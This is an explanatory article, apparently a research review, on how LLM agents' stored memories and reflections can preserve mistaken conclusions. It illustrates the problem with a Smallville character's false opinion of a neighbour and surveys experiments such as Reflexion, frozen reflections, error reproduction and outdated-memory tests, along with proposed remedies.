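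In every world, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Each hour, 56.5% of the pairs that had recently started talking fell silent, and only 1.4% of silent pairs resumed. If every silent pair resumed at that hourly rate, about 29% would talk again within a day. Silence therefore tended to last but could end, as Klaus's avoidance of Nora can once she is able to start a conversation herself.

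Two agents in these worlds may be silent toward each other without any dislike between them. An agent had 49 possible partners and no reason to keep in touch with all of them. Messages also triggered notifications, so a pair that stopped writing to each other lost one of the usual prompts to start again.

Alisch and colleagues then used probes, which detect signs of particular emotions and traits in a model's internal activity, to compare what the two agents in each pair expressed during their first two hours of contact. A pair counted as lasting if it stayed in contact for seven consecutive hours. On average, 4.2% of talking pairs became lasting ones each hour. The rate was about 5.5% for pairs that expressed similar traits unusually strongly, and about 2.5% for the group of mismatched pairs least likely to last. Similarity between the agents' measured personalities didn't predict which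 pairs would last.

The same pairs re-formed across worlds more often than the agents' general sociability would explain. Pairs that lasted in at least five of the ten worlds were 2.7 times as common as expected. If chance events at the first meeting had decided everything, each run should have produced different pairs. A promising first conversation may therefore be a sign that two agents suit each other rather than the cause of their bond.

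The findings also depended on the set-up. First contact didn't predict lasting pairs in ten worlds that used Llama 4 Scout, and particular pairs recurred only in the main configuration. Even there, first contact didn't improve predictions that already accounted for how much a pair talked.

In a second experiment, Alisch and colleagues tested the influence of memory more directly by giving agents the accumulated memory of an agent with a strongly authoritarian personality. In a separate test, they swapped the agents' character descriptions instead. Across 20 pairs of agents, either change moved the recipient's answers on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Memory had a slightly larger effect than the character description. When two agents in a running world exchanged both memory and conversation history, each behaved like the other from its next turn.

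An agent's accumulated memories can thus matter about as much as its assigned persona. This helps explain how Isabella could drift, and it means a mistaken memory could have lasting effects. The swap doesn't show which memories were responsible, because it moved observations and conclusions together. The main description of the framework mentions neither a retrieval score nor a separate reflection step, so the result can't be attributed to Smallville's version of either. All 20 pairs also used the same authoritarian donor, whose memories may have been unusually influential.

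### When the goal is in every prompt

*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used a design much closer to Smallville, with scored retrieval, importance ratings and reflections. Each agent had an explicit goal connected to a social event, such as hosting a coffee tasting. Information about the event was spread unevenly among the agents, so they had to talk to one another to make it happen.

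Gao and colleagues wanted to improve the agents' individual decisions. While a simulation ran, annotators saw three candidate outputs for a step such as a plan, a reflection or a line of dialogue, and picked the best or wrote their own. This produced 57,239 pairs of preferred and rejected outputs across 30 events. The team trained three smaller language models on these pairs and tested the trained models on ten new events, running each event three times for three simulated days.

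Two larger language models rated, on a five-point scale, how well each agent stayed in character and advanced its goal. Training raised the score for Llama 3.1 8B from 2.28 to 3.08, close to the 3.25 for agents under human control. It also raised the share of time that Qwen2.5 14B spent coordinating the event from 8% to 36%.

Before training, the agents tended to neglect their goals rather than cling to them. In one run, Isabella was supposed to host a coffee tasting but invited nobody, another agent spread false details about it, and no one came. After training, she told others about it, they passed the news on, and most of the participants attended.

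The software included each agent's goal in the context for every decision, so the agents didn't have to infer their goals from memory. The study therefore can't show whether a mistaken reflection about a goal would persist. It measured how well agents fulfilled the goals they were given, and none of the scores tracked whether an early interpretation persisted despite contrary evidence.

The annotators agreed with the model's first choice of importance rating only 29.3% of the time, slightly below the one in three expected by chance. Only one person judged each step, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between people. Gao and colleagues then replaced only the importance ratings with improved ones, a comparison that bears on how much retrieval affects behaviour. The score for character and goals changed by −0.03 to +0.07 across five models, whereas the full training raised it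 by 0.39 to 0.80.

Better importance ratings therefore made little difference to what these agents did, even though the ratings help determine which memories the model receives. A badly rated memory may not matter if the prompt already includes the goal. Klaus's prompt has no such fixed statement about Nora, so his behaviour towards her could depend much more on which memories the software retrieves.

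## Experiments on whether stored conclusions preserve errors

Klaus's opinion of Nora would be hard to judge right or wrong, because nothing in a simulated town settles whether a neighbour is really unfriendly. Researchers have learned more about mistaken conclusions from agents that do tasks, such as putting a cool mug in a coffee machine or answering a question from hospital records. A program can check whether such an agent succeeded, and sometimes whether the conclusion it wrote names the right object.

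Some agents in these experiments receive their last few conclusions in every prompt, and others receive records of similar tasks. Smallville's agents instead retrieve memories by recency, importance and relevance. The experiments can therefore help show whether an agent keeps acting on a false conclusion that is in its prompt, but not how often Smallville's retrieval score would put one there.

### Learning from failed attempts

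*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that attempts the same task repeatedly. When an attempt fails, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do next. The software then resets the environment and adds the reflection to the agent's prompt for the next attempt. It usually keeps only the latest one to three reflections, so it needs no retrieval score.

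In one example, the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picks up the mug but looks for the lamp in the wrong place and fails. In its reflection, the agent notes that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

On ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks described in text, the agent with reflections eventually solved 130 of 134, while the same agent without them stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, adding reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than adding only the latest trajectory. Reflections didn't help on WebShop, the simulated online shop, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving.

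They also tested reflection on 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them without reflection and 68% when it wrote tests for its code and then reflected on the results. When it reflected without tests, it solved only 52%. It had no way to check whether its code was already correct, so it kept making edits, some of them harmful. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four problems, but it suggests that reflection could also introduce errors in Smallville, where agents reflect without anything like a test.

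The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* explains how a false lesson could become permanent, which it calls self-reinforcing error. For example, an agent might conclude that an API, an interface through which one program calls another, always returns an error with a certain setting. The agent would then avoid that setting and never collect the evidence that would overturn its conclusion. The survey also warns of over-generalisation, in which an agent applies a lesson from one situation to another where it doesn't hold.

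Klaus's avoidance of Nora follows the same pattern. But the survey gives no figures for how often this happens, and avoiding a setting that really is broken would be sensible.

In Reflexion, every new attempt begins with a correct description of the task, so the agent can't miss the evidence as easily. If it still gets the task wrong, a missing description can't be the cause.

### The mug and the tomato

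In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found such errors in published logs of Reflexion runs. In these runs, gpt-3.5-turbo had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld environments. An environment consists of a household and a task.

They first measured how often the agent repeated itself. A reflection counts as a repeat if its text is at least 0.85 similar to an earlier reflection, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an environment with *n* reflections,

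repetition rate = (number of repeats) / (*n* − 1)

The denominator leaves out the first reflection, which has nothing to repeat. Dixit and colleagues call an environment frozen if its repetition rate is at least 0.5.

Of the 50 environments in which the agent wrote any reflections, 16 were frozen. The agent wrote 121 reflections in those 16 environments, and none of them named the object in the task. In one environment, the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent pursued the tomato task for 14 trials, although the prompt correctly described the mug task at the start of each trial.

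The agent made similar errors in other frozen environments. In some, it replaced both the object and the destination, and in others it replaced only the object. In another, it spent its first three attempts following a search route from a different household.

A reflection can leave out an object without being false. For example, advice to open drawers before searching them could be useful even if it doesn't mention a mug. A reflection could also name the mug and still misdiagnose the failure, an error that Dixit and colleagues acknowledge their measure misses.

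The agent needed an average of 7.6 trials to solve the frozen environments and 1.5 to solve the others. Repetition correlated strongly with the number of trials (0.808), but part of that correlation comes from how repetition is measured. An agent that succeeds after one failure has written only one reflection, so it has had no chance to repeat itself. Harder tasks also produce more failures, and so more chances for repetition.

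### What happened without the memory

To test whether the reflections caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen environments and wiped the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved only two, though it should have solved most of them if false reflections were all that held it back. It solved both in one trial, compared with seven and eight in the original runs. It did not solve the other 14 within the ten-trial limit, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to a lack of ability.

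Their results table casts doubt on this interpretation. Its summary row lists the original agent as solving 0 of the 16 environments, but the column above gives the number of trials it took to solve each one, and 12 of these numbers are below ten. The numbers add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections. The match makes sense if the agent wrote one reflection after every failure and stopped when it succeeded.

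If the column is right, the original agent solved 12 of the 16 environments within ten trials, including ten that the agent without memory failed to solve. Memory would then have helped in ten environments and hurt in two, even though none of the reflections named the right object. The difference could instead come from some other change between the old and new runs, such as the version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Running the agent with and without memory side by side would help settle the question.

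Even the two rescued environments are ambiguous evidence. If "one trial" means the first attempt, memory can't explain the difference on that attempt, because a standard Reflexion run also starts with an empty memory. But an agent that can easily solve the task would still be unlikely to fail seven or eight times in a row, so the reflections probably did some harm.

The logs therefore show that an agent can repeat a false conclusion many times even when its prompt contains the correct information, but not how much the conclusion affects the agent's success.

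### Reflections based on extracted failures

Dixit and colleagues tried two changes to the reflection step. The first required the agent to quote the failed action before explaining the failure and making a new plan. With this change, the agent solved the same two environments it had solved without memory.

For the second change, a program searched the trajectory for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and put these failures into the reflection prompt along with the task. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86% (134 of 156), and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved 3 of the 16 environments. In the third, the list of failures led the agent to look for a different desk lamp.

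The rise to 86% is weaker evidence that the reflections changed than the lower repetition rate is, because the new prompt includes the task and an instruction to name the exact objects. 13 environments remained unsolved, so more accurate reflections weren't enough to solve most of these tasks.

A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without either change, but it still solved only two environments. Its repetition rate was 0.53, so on average its reflections were still repetitive enough to count as frozen. It also made a new kind of error in one environment, where it submitted parts of a numbered plan as if they were actions for nine trials in a row.

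Dixit and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem is pass-or-fail feedback, which doesn't show the agent which step went wrong. In their comparison, the share of frozen cases was 32% on ALFWorld, 82% on WebShop and 46% on HotPotQA, all of which give pass-or-fail feedback. The share was 17% on HumanEval, a programming test where the agent can see which check its code failed.

The explanation is plausible, but Dixit and colleagues describe the figures in the comparison in two contradictory ways. Their table gives average repetition rates of 0.64 for ALFWorld, 0.83 for WebShop and 0.059 for HotPotQA. Their text gives the same figures, as percentages, for how often the agent corrected a wrong answer on its next attempt. This is a serious problem for the comparison because a high repetition rate is bad and a high correction rate is good.

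The HotPotQA figure can't be a repetition rate. If 46 of 100 questions had a rate of at least 0.5, the average over all 100 would be at least 0.23. Dixit and colleagues also describe the 46 as questions the agent never answered correctly, which is a different definition of "frozen".

The programming results are also mixed. Dixit and colleagues gave the agent the exact failed check for the four frozen HumanEval problems. The agent solved two of the four both before and after this change, but not the same two. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems on the first attempt and wrote no reflections about them. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and 1.00.

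### Errors in raw records

An agent can also repeat errors from memories that contain no general conclusions. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store each task with what they did, then retrieve records of similar tasks as examples. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another plans a car's path, and the third identifies attacks on networked devices.

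The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Some resemblance is expected, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

A comparison with the driving agent gives better evidence that errors spread. Xiong and colleagues gave the agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. The agent did better from the start with the correct paths. When it stored everything it did, the gap grew as records accumulated, which suggests that it was copying errors from old records into new ones and then copying them again.

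They also compared four rules for what to store. All the agents started with a small set of examples:

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Everything | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Records a language model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Records checked against the correct answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

The percentages are success rates. Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third. Checking records against the correct answer worked best for all three. Having a language model approve what was stored helped a lot with hospital records but not with driving, where the agent still did worse than with its original examples.

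Keeping raw records therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent won't repeat errors. But Xiong and colleagues' records serve as examples for the agent to imitate, whereas most Smallville observations only describe what happened. If Klaus's stream records that Nora didn't answer him, her silence isn't an example for the model to copy. A record that Klaus walked past her is closer to one, since the model might use it as a guide to his behavior.

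### Stored, discarded or never written

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared raw records with conclusions on the benchmarks ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (elementary science tasks). They used the models Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on a separate set of tasks.

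One version of the agent stored trajectories, another stored conclusions such as rules and strategies, and a third stored both. Wang and colleagues' own design, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and has the model write conclusions only when a task calls for them. For each new task, the software retrieves up to five trajectories from similar tasks. It can give the agent these trajectories unchanged or have the model turn them into actions to imitate, a general strategy, or mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these based on how well each has worked on similar tasks. After the task, the software discards the written guidance and keeps only the new trajectory and its outcome.

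After ten rounds, the average success rates over the nine combinations of model and benchmark were:

| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, with conclusions written on demand and discarded | 59.9% |
| Stored trajectories | 53.5% |
| Stored trajectories and conclusions | 49.3% |
| Stored conclusions | 49.0% |

Stored conclusions were less useful than stored trajectories in seven of the nine combinations, but the agent that used them beat ReAct in all nine. ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting and stores no experience from earlier tasks, averaged 40.6%. The stored conclusions therefore helped overall, despite any errors they contained.

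Anti-Persistence differs from the other versions in more than whether it stores conclusions. It also has the selector, which may account for part of its lead. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison, in which the agent wrote guidance for the current task either way and the software then either discarded it or stored it for later tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Stored | Gain from discarding |
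|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 points |

Discarding the guidance was better than storing it in all four cases. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, storing it brought the agent below the 29.3% that ReAct achieved with the same model.

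This is the best evidence so far that storing conclusions can be harmful in itself, since both versions could use newly written conclusions. But the stored conclusions needn't have been false. A correct strategy for heating a potato may be a poor guide to finding a lamp. The agents also had a fixed limit on text from memory, so an old conclusion could displace a useful trajectory.

Another experiment suggests that false conclusions are only part of the problem. On WebShop, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new conclusion before the agent stored it. For the agent that stored only conclusions, this raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved conclusions to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Some false conclusions may have passed the filter, and the researchers had no data on how much these results vary by chance. Still, if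 falsehood were the only problem, approved conclusions should have done much less damage.

In a third experiment, deliberately false advice did surprisingly little harm. On 30 tasks that involved using apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without stored advice, 40% with correct advice and 20% with incorrect advice. The drop with incorrect advice amounts to about one task. A model can evidently sometimes recover from a bad rule, at least when it receives the rule once and can see how the apps respond.

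### How a deleted error can return

Wang and colleagues also describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which an error could persist after the conclusion containing it is deleted. Suppose an agent stores the false rule that a certain API setting always fails. With this rule in its prompt, it completes 20 tasks without using the setting. The software then deletes the rule but keeps the trajectories. When the model next extracts lessons from them, it may write the same rule again because every successful run avoided the setting.

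They divide the process into three steps. In the first, exposure, the software asks the model to write a new conclusion from records that include at least one made while a faulty conclusion was in the prompt. In the second, generation, the new conclusion is also faulty. In the third, admission, the software stores it. If *q* is the probability of exposure, α the probability of generation given exposure, and η the probability of admission given both, then

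probability of storing a faulty conclusion after exposure = *q* × α × η

Suppose half of all new conclusions involve exposure, 40% of those are faulty, and the software stores half of the faulty ones. With these invented figures, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so one new conclusion in ten would involve exposure, be faulty, and be stored. A designer could lower that share at any step, for example by leaving out suspect trajectories or checking conclusions before storing them.

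The formula applies to one new conclusion at a time. All three probabilities can change as the memory changes, so the formula doesn't imply that errors multiply from round to round. The model can also make new mistakes, so an error in the new conclusion may not come from the old one.

Deleting a conclusion also leaves behind any later conclusions the model has already drawn from the affected trajectories. In Klaus's case, the software could delete the reflection that Nora is unfriendly, but his stream would still include his decision to walk past her and his plan to leave early. If the model had since concluded from these that Klaus prefers to keep to himself, that reflection would remain too. The software could delete the later entries too if it could identify them. Smallville's pointers link a reflection to the memories it cites, but they don't link Klaus's actions to the reflections in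 the prompt when the model chose those actions.

Anti-Persistence never stores conclusions, so it reduces the probability of admission to zero. It doesn't completely break the cycle, because faulty guidance can still affect a trajectory before the software discards that guidance, and the model may later draw the same guidance from the trajectory.

To look for signs that stored conclusions reproduce errors, Wang and colleagues traced which conclusions had been in the prompt when the agent produced each trajectory. They flagged a conclusion as potentially harmful if the agent's success rate on test tasks was at least 5 percentage points lower when it retrieved the conclusion than when it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, a new conclusion was more likely to be flagged if at least one of its parents was. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

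This pattern doesn't show that the parents caused the errors. Suppose tasks that involve heating an object are harder than others. The agent would retrieve rules about heating mainly on those tasks and often fail, so even a correct rule could be flagged. A later rule about heating would probably be flagged for the same reason, even though it had inherited no error.

The flags are also unreliable for conclusions the agent rarely used. A conclusion could be flagged after three retrievals, and one unlucky failure in three tasks changes the success rate by 33 points. Wang and colleagues don't report how many conclusions were in each group, and they note that they haven't checked the totals against the detailed logs. They fairly describe the result as an association consistent with error reproduction.

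### Social agents and stronger models

Social agents lack some of the safeguards against wrong conclusions that task agents have. The Reflexion agent with the tomato received the correct task at every attempt, and each failure was a sign that something was wrong. If Klaus avoids Nora, his prompt may contain nothing that contradicts his opinion of her, and no program reports that he has failed. GPT-4's programming results declined when it reflected without tests, which suggests that this lack of feedback matters.

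On the other hand, a mistake about a person is less likely to be in every prompt. A Reflexion agent works on one task, and its few reflections are all advice about that task, whereas Klaus's reflection about Nora matters only when she is involved. The facts in these experiments also stayed the same throughout a task, but a neighbour can change. None of the experiments tested how long an agent keeps a conclusion that was correct when the model wrote it but later became outdated.

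Of the memories that Wang and colleagues tested, the one that stored both trajectories and conclusions is the most like a memory stream. Its results depended heavily on the model. The table below averages Wang and colleagues' success rates over the three benchmarks:

| Model | No memory (ReAct) | Trajectories | Conclusions | Both | Written on demand and discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 43.9% |
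| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5% | 59.6% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 53.4% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |

Adding conclusions to stored trajectories lowered the score of Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models on these tasks, by about 10 points. It lowered Qwen3-Coder-Next's score by between 4 and 5 points and raised the score of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest model, by more than 2. With Gemma, storing both trajectories and conclusions was almost as good as discarding the conclusions.

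Three models aren't enough to establish a trend, and Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld was above 90% with every kind of memory, which left little room for a difference. Some of Llama's losses also don't seem to result from false beliefs. On ScienceWorld, the agent with both kinds of memory averaged only 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 for the agent with trajectories alone. In most cases it seems to have stopped almost immediately rather than pursued the wrong goal.

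Stronger models will probably make fewer errors like the tomato one, since the correct task was in the prompt and gpt-4o-mini already got the object right every time. None of these experiments used one of today's strongest models as the agent, so they may well overstate how often a current agent would contradict its instructions.

A more capable model helps less when the prompt lacks the information needed to notice the error. Xiong and colleagues observed experience-following in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as well as in the smaller gpt-4o-mini. Capable models are usually right to use relevant experience. If Klaus's prompt includes the conclusion that Nora is unfriendly but leaves out the crying child, even an excellent model has little reason to doubt that conclusion.

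## Ways to keep reflections open to correction

If the software retrieved the memory of the crying child along with the reflection that Nora is unfriendly, the model would have some reason to doubt the reflection. A designer can make changes like this to how the software retrieves memories, how the model writes reflections, or how the software later maintains the stream. Researchers have proposed far more of these changes than they have tested, and few of the tests involved simulated characters.

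### When the software recalls memories

If the software stops resetting the last-access time of reflections, each reflection ages from the moment the model wrote it. In the example of Klaus and Maria, the reflection would score about 1.73 once it was 44 hours old, however often the software had retrieved it. The new observation would score 2.06 and outrank it. The change has less effect in a longer stream, and it makes no difference to this pair under the weights in the released Smallville code.

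Measuring recency from a memory's creation would make correct conclusions fade as fast as wrong ones. The model would have to keep rewriting the reflection that Klaus is dedicated to his research, or his plans would lose direction. UXAgent already measures recency this way, but its shopping sessions are too short to show what happens to old conclusions.

Weights by memory type, which UXAgent also has, can offset a high importance rating or a close match to the query. Cutting every reflection's score by a fifth would put Klaus's reflection at 1.98, just below the observation, but it would also lower the scores of his accurate reflections by the same proportion. A quota is less sensitive to the exact numbers. If the software reserves half the places in the prompt for observations, reflections can't take those places, though the observations that fill them may not be the ones that contradict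 the reflections.

Hindsight, a memory system that Sheverev and colleagues tested, goes further by keeping opinions in a separate store from facts, experiences and observations. When every system could return about the same amount of text, Hindsight scored 6.53 out of 10, compared with 7.25 for a plain search of the original text. This gap is smaller than the roughly one-point difference that the judging could reliably detect. The questions were also about research papers, so the test provides little evidence about whether separating opinions helps an agent revise them.

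A less demanding option is for the software to label each reflection in the prompt with a few words, such as "inferred on Monday from one encounter". A label doesn't affect which memories the software retrieves, but it might stop the model from treating a conclusion as a separate piece of evidence. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* similarly recommends that assistants give a user's own statement priority over the agent's inference. In Smallville, retrieved memories are condensed into a short summary. Belem and colleagues' results on paraphrasing suggest that the model would often drop the label in that step, so the software should probably add the label again afterward.

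Smallville's pointers would also let the software retrieve the cited observations along with each reflection, so the model could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This takes up a lot of room, since five reflections that each cite four memories could add 20 entries to the prompt. The model also chose the cited memories to support its conclusion, so Klaus's reflection may cite Nora's silence but not the crying child, which is a separate entry. To include the child, the software could also fetch whatever Klaus perceived within a few minutes of each cited observation. It should fetch all these memories without resetting their last-access times. Otherwise, every use of the reflection would raise the recency scores of its supporting evidence but not those of the contrary evidence.

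### When the model writes a reflection

A stricter evidence rule could prevent some mistaken reflections from entering the stream. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes requiring an agent to cite specific events for each reflection, such as three separate failures before concluding that an API is unreliable. Smallville's reflections are already supposed to include citations, but there is no minimum number, and plans and earlier reflections count as evidence. If the software required three observations from different days, the model couldn't conclude that Nora is unfriendly after one missed greeting.

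Such a rule would make agents slow to learn from single events, even when one event is enough. If a neighbour breaks into Klaus's room, Klaus should be able to form an opinion of the neighbour from that one event instead of needing three. The survey also points out that the cited events may be unrepresentative. Dixit and colleagues tested a related method, in which a program extracted the failures for the model to explain. This made the reflections more accurate, but few of the failed tasks then succeeded.

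Excluding reflections as evidence would stop the model from counting an observation again through conclusions based on it. But it would also make abstract conclusions harder to reach. If every reflection cites four memories, a conclusion two levels up can draw on 16 observations, and without the intermediate reflections the model would need all 16 in the prompt at once. As a compromise, the model could read earlier reflections but cite only observations.

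Neither version removes the influence of Klaus's own behaviour. His decision to walk past Nora is an observation, so the model could still cite it as evidence that the two don't get on. Wang and colleagues' agent, which discarded its conclusions after use, had the same weakness.

The software could also prompt the model for evidence against a reflection before storing it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* proposes a similar check, in which the agent periodically challenges its stored beliefs with counterexamples. The extra check before storage would require at least one more request per reflection. The model might also find fault with a sound conclusion just because it was prompted to, much as GPT-4 damaged correct programs when it reflected without tests.

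### Similarity search and contradictions

The software has to search the stream to find evidence against a reflection, but an embedding search is poor at distinguishing evidence against a claim from evidence for it. Li, Etoglu and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, compared measures of text similarity on pairs of sentences that agree or conflict. In one example, they compared two sentences with a reference sentence saying that caffeine consumption doesn't affect growth. On a scale where 100 is identical, the embedding similarity was 81 for "Drinking coffee does not affect your growth" and 77 for "Drinking coffee will stunt your growth".

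On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the averages were 70.8 for correct statements and 63.1 for incorrect ones. The gap was much wider on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that describe everyday scenes, where the embedding scores were 65.7 for correct sentences and 33.4 for incorrect ones.

If contradictory sentences get similar scores, a query about whether Nora is unfriendly should also match observations of her being friendly, which helps recall. But similarity would then be a poor way to tell whether a memory supports or contradicts a reflection, so the model has to read the results and judge that itself. A program that merges near-duplicates could merge a claim with its opposite. Searching for "Nora is friendly" instead of "Nora is unfriendly" may also return mostly the same memories, so a second search would add little.

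Li and colleagues trained their own measure, MATCHA, to bring a sentence closer to a correct paraphrase and push it away from a contradiction. On TruthfulQA, it gave correct statements an average of 62.5 and incorrect ones 15.9. They also used each measure to sort the pairs into matches and mismatches at a fixed cutoff, and graded the sorting by macro-F1, the average of the two groups' scores. A group's score is high only if the measure finds most of its pairs and includes few from the other group. The embeddings scored 34 out of 100, about the same as calling every pair a match. MATCHA scored 61, which is much better but still leaves many mistakes.

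They designed it to grade generated text and didn't test it on memory retrieval. Evidence about people also rarely contradicts a reflection outright. An unfriendly neighbour can wave once, so "Nora waved to Klaus" counts against the reflection without refuting it.

### When the software maintains the stream

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* proposes retiring any reflection that has gone a set time without validation, or lowering confidence in it until new evidence confirms it. Either rule would stop a first impression from lasting indefinitely. The time limit should be counted from the last independent confirmation, not the last retrieval. In MemoryBank, a chatbot memory the survey describes, entries fade unless they are used often. Under that rule, Klaus's conclusion about someone he meets every day might never fade, because he would keep retrieving it.

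Letting reflections expire won't help if the model keeps reaching the same conclusion. Reflexion normally keeps at most three reflections because, as Sheverev and colleagues explain, having more gives the agent contradictory advice. That limit should have removed the first mistaken reflection about the tomato within a few attempts, but the model kept replacing old reflections with new ones containing the same error.

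The survey also suggests keeping new memories in a temporary store for a probation period, until the software has rechecked them, removed duplicates and rated their importance. Nora's six pleasant mornings might then happen early enough to keep the first impression out of long-term memory. This is only a proposal, and someone would still have to decide how long probation lasts and what happens when the temporary store is full.

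Pruning by usefulness removes memories that don't lead to good results, even if they are often retrieved. This worked well in the simulation described in *When to Forget*, but Smallville's software has no record of success. Pruning can also delete entries that are rarely used but very important, such as the survey's example of an instruction never to call a production database directly, which might come up only once in months.

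Outdated memories are hard to recognise because, as Luo and colleagues note, they often fail without any obvious sign and their wording can remain highly relevant to the query. Some systems therefore check for conflicts whenever new information arrives. According to Sheverev and colleagues, Mem0 updates a stored fact when a new one conflicts with it. Graphiti stores the dates when each fact became true and stopped being true, so it can still answer where a user lived in February. A-MEM rewrites the descriptions and tags of older notes when it links a new note to them. Memory-R1 learns from about 152 practice questions when to add, update or delete an entry.

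Dates work better for addresses than for opinions, because a neighbour rarely stops being unfriendly on a particular day. Rewriting old notes is also risky, because if the new note is wrong, A-MEM could spread the error to notes that were correct.

### How often agents use obsolete memories

In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) built a test in which information keeps going out of date. They simulated ten users talking to an assistant over a week, a month or three months, and changed the users' preferences, activities and goals along the way. A three-month history averaged 1,991 conversations and 1,171 changes to what the assistant should remember, and 37% of those changes were updates or deletions. They then asked questions and checked whether the answers included current facts and left out outdated ones.

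Their score subtracts a penalty for outdated facts:

score = max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *F*))

*P* is the share of the required facts that the answer includes, *F* is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the outdated facts' share of all the criteria. Suppose a question has six required facts and four outdated ones, so λ = 0.4. An answer with all six required facts and two outdated ones has *P* = 1 and *F* = 0.5. It scores 0.8, whereas it would get full marks on an ordinary recall test.

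Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems on recalling facts, reasoning from them and making recommendations. The average penalty on the combined score for the three tasks, which has a maximum of 300, rose from 18.2 points for one-week histories to 29.5 for three-month ones. Recall of current facts also fell, so the penalty grew from about an eighth of the unpenalised score to more than a quarter. Some of this growth may come from the questions, because λ rises if longer histories give each question a larger share of outdated facts to avoid.

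Built-in revision didn't reliably prevent the problem. The penalty for A-MEM, which rewrites old notes, rose from 9.1 to 37.9. The penalty for Mem0, which updates facts when they conflict, rose only from 10.4 to 12.3, but Mem0 also recalled the fewest current facts in the three-month test. The systems differ in too many ways for these results to isolate the effect of revision.

The researchers also read 75 wrong answers in total, taken from the best system on each of three tasks. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. In one, the assistant suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. Incomplete retrieval was the main problem in the other two tasks and accounted for 50 of the 75 errors overall. The two problems can overlap, as when an assistant retrieves an old preference but not the update.

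Every system used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, to write its answers. The users were simulated, and the test did not cover social relationships. The outdated entries also came from what users had said, not from the agent's own conclusions. A similar test with reflections might produce worse results, because users don't tell the agent when a reflection is no longer true.

A good score on forgetting doesn't always mean that the memory was corrected. *CMI-Mem* (2026) reports results on a selective-forgetting test whose expected answers are deliberately false. The model that writes the answer may detect that a retrieved statement is false and answer from what it learned in training instead. A small model and a much larger one both scored 44.2 when managing the memory for the same answering model. A test of reflections should therefore examine the stored text as well as the agent's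 answers.

### Training the model that writes the memory

All these remedies leave the language model unchanged. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines training instead. Its agent's memory is a single text, which the model rewrites after every action using the old text, the action and the latest observation. This is more like Smallville's agent summary than its memory stream, because each version replaces the last. Choi and colleagues call the tendency of wrong claims to persist from one version to the next "self-consistency bias".

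They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to imitate recorded demonstrations. Then they compared four additional training targets, separately and together. The first trains the model's internal representation of the memory to predict whether the agent has just finished a subtask or made an invalid move. The second trains it to predict the next observation and memory. The third trains it to match the embedding of a reference memory, and the fourth limits how much it changes when someone edits the old memory.

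For the fourth target, the training software deletes a sentence from the old memory, swaps an object or place, or inserts a new statement. It then computes

ρ = (change in the new representation) / (change in the old memory's embedding)

and applies a penalty of (ρ − 1)² when ρ is greater than 1. The penalty therefore discourages the model from amplifying an edit. If the model simply copies a false statement into the new memory, ρ should be somewhere near 1, and the penalty would be small or zero. So the target doesn't directly discourage the kind of persistence that Choi and colleagues describe.

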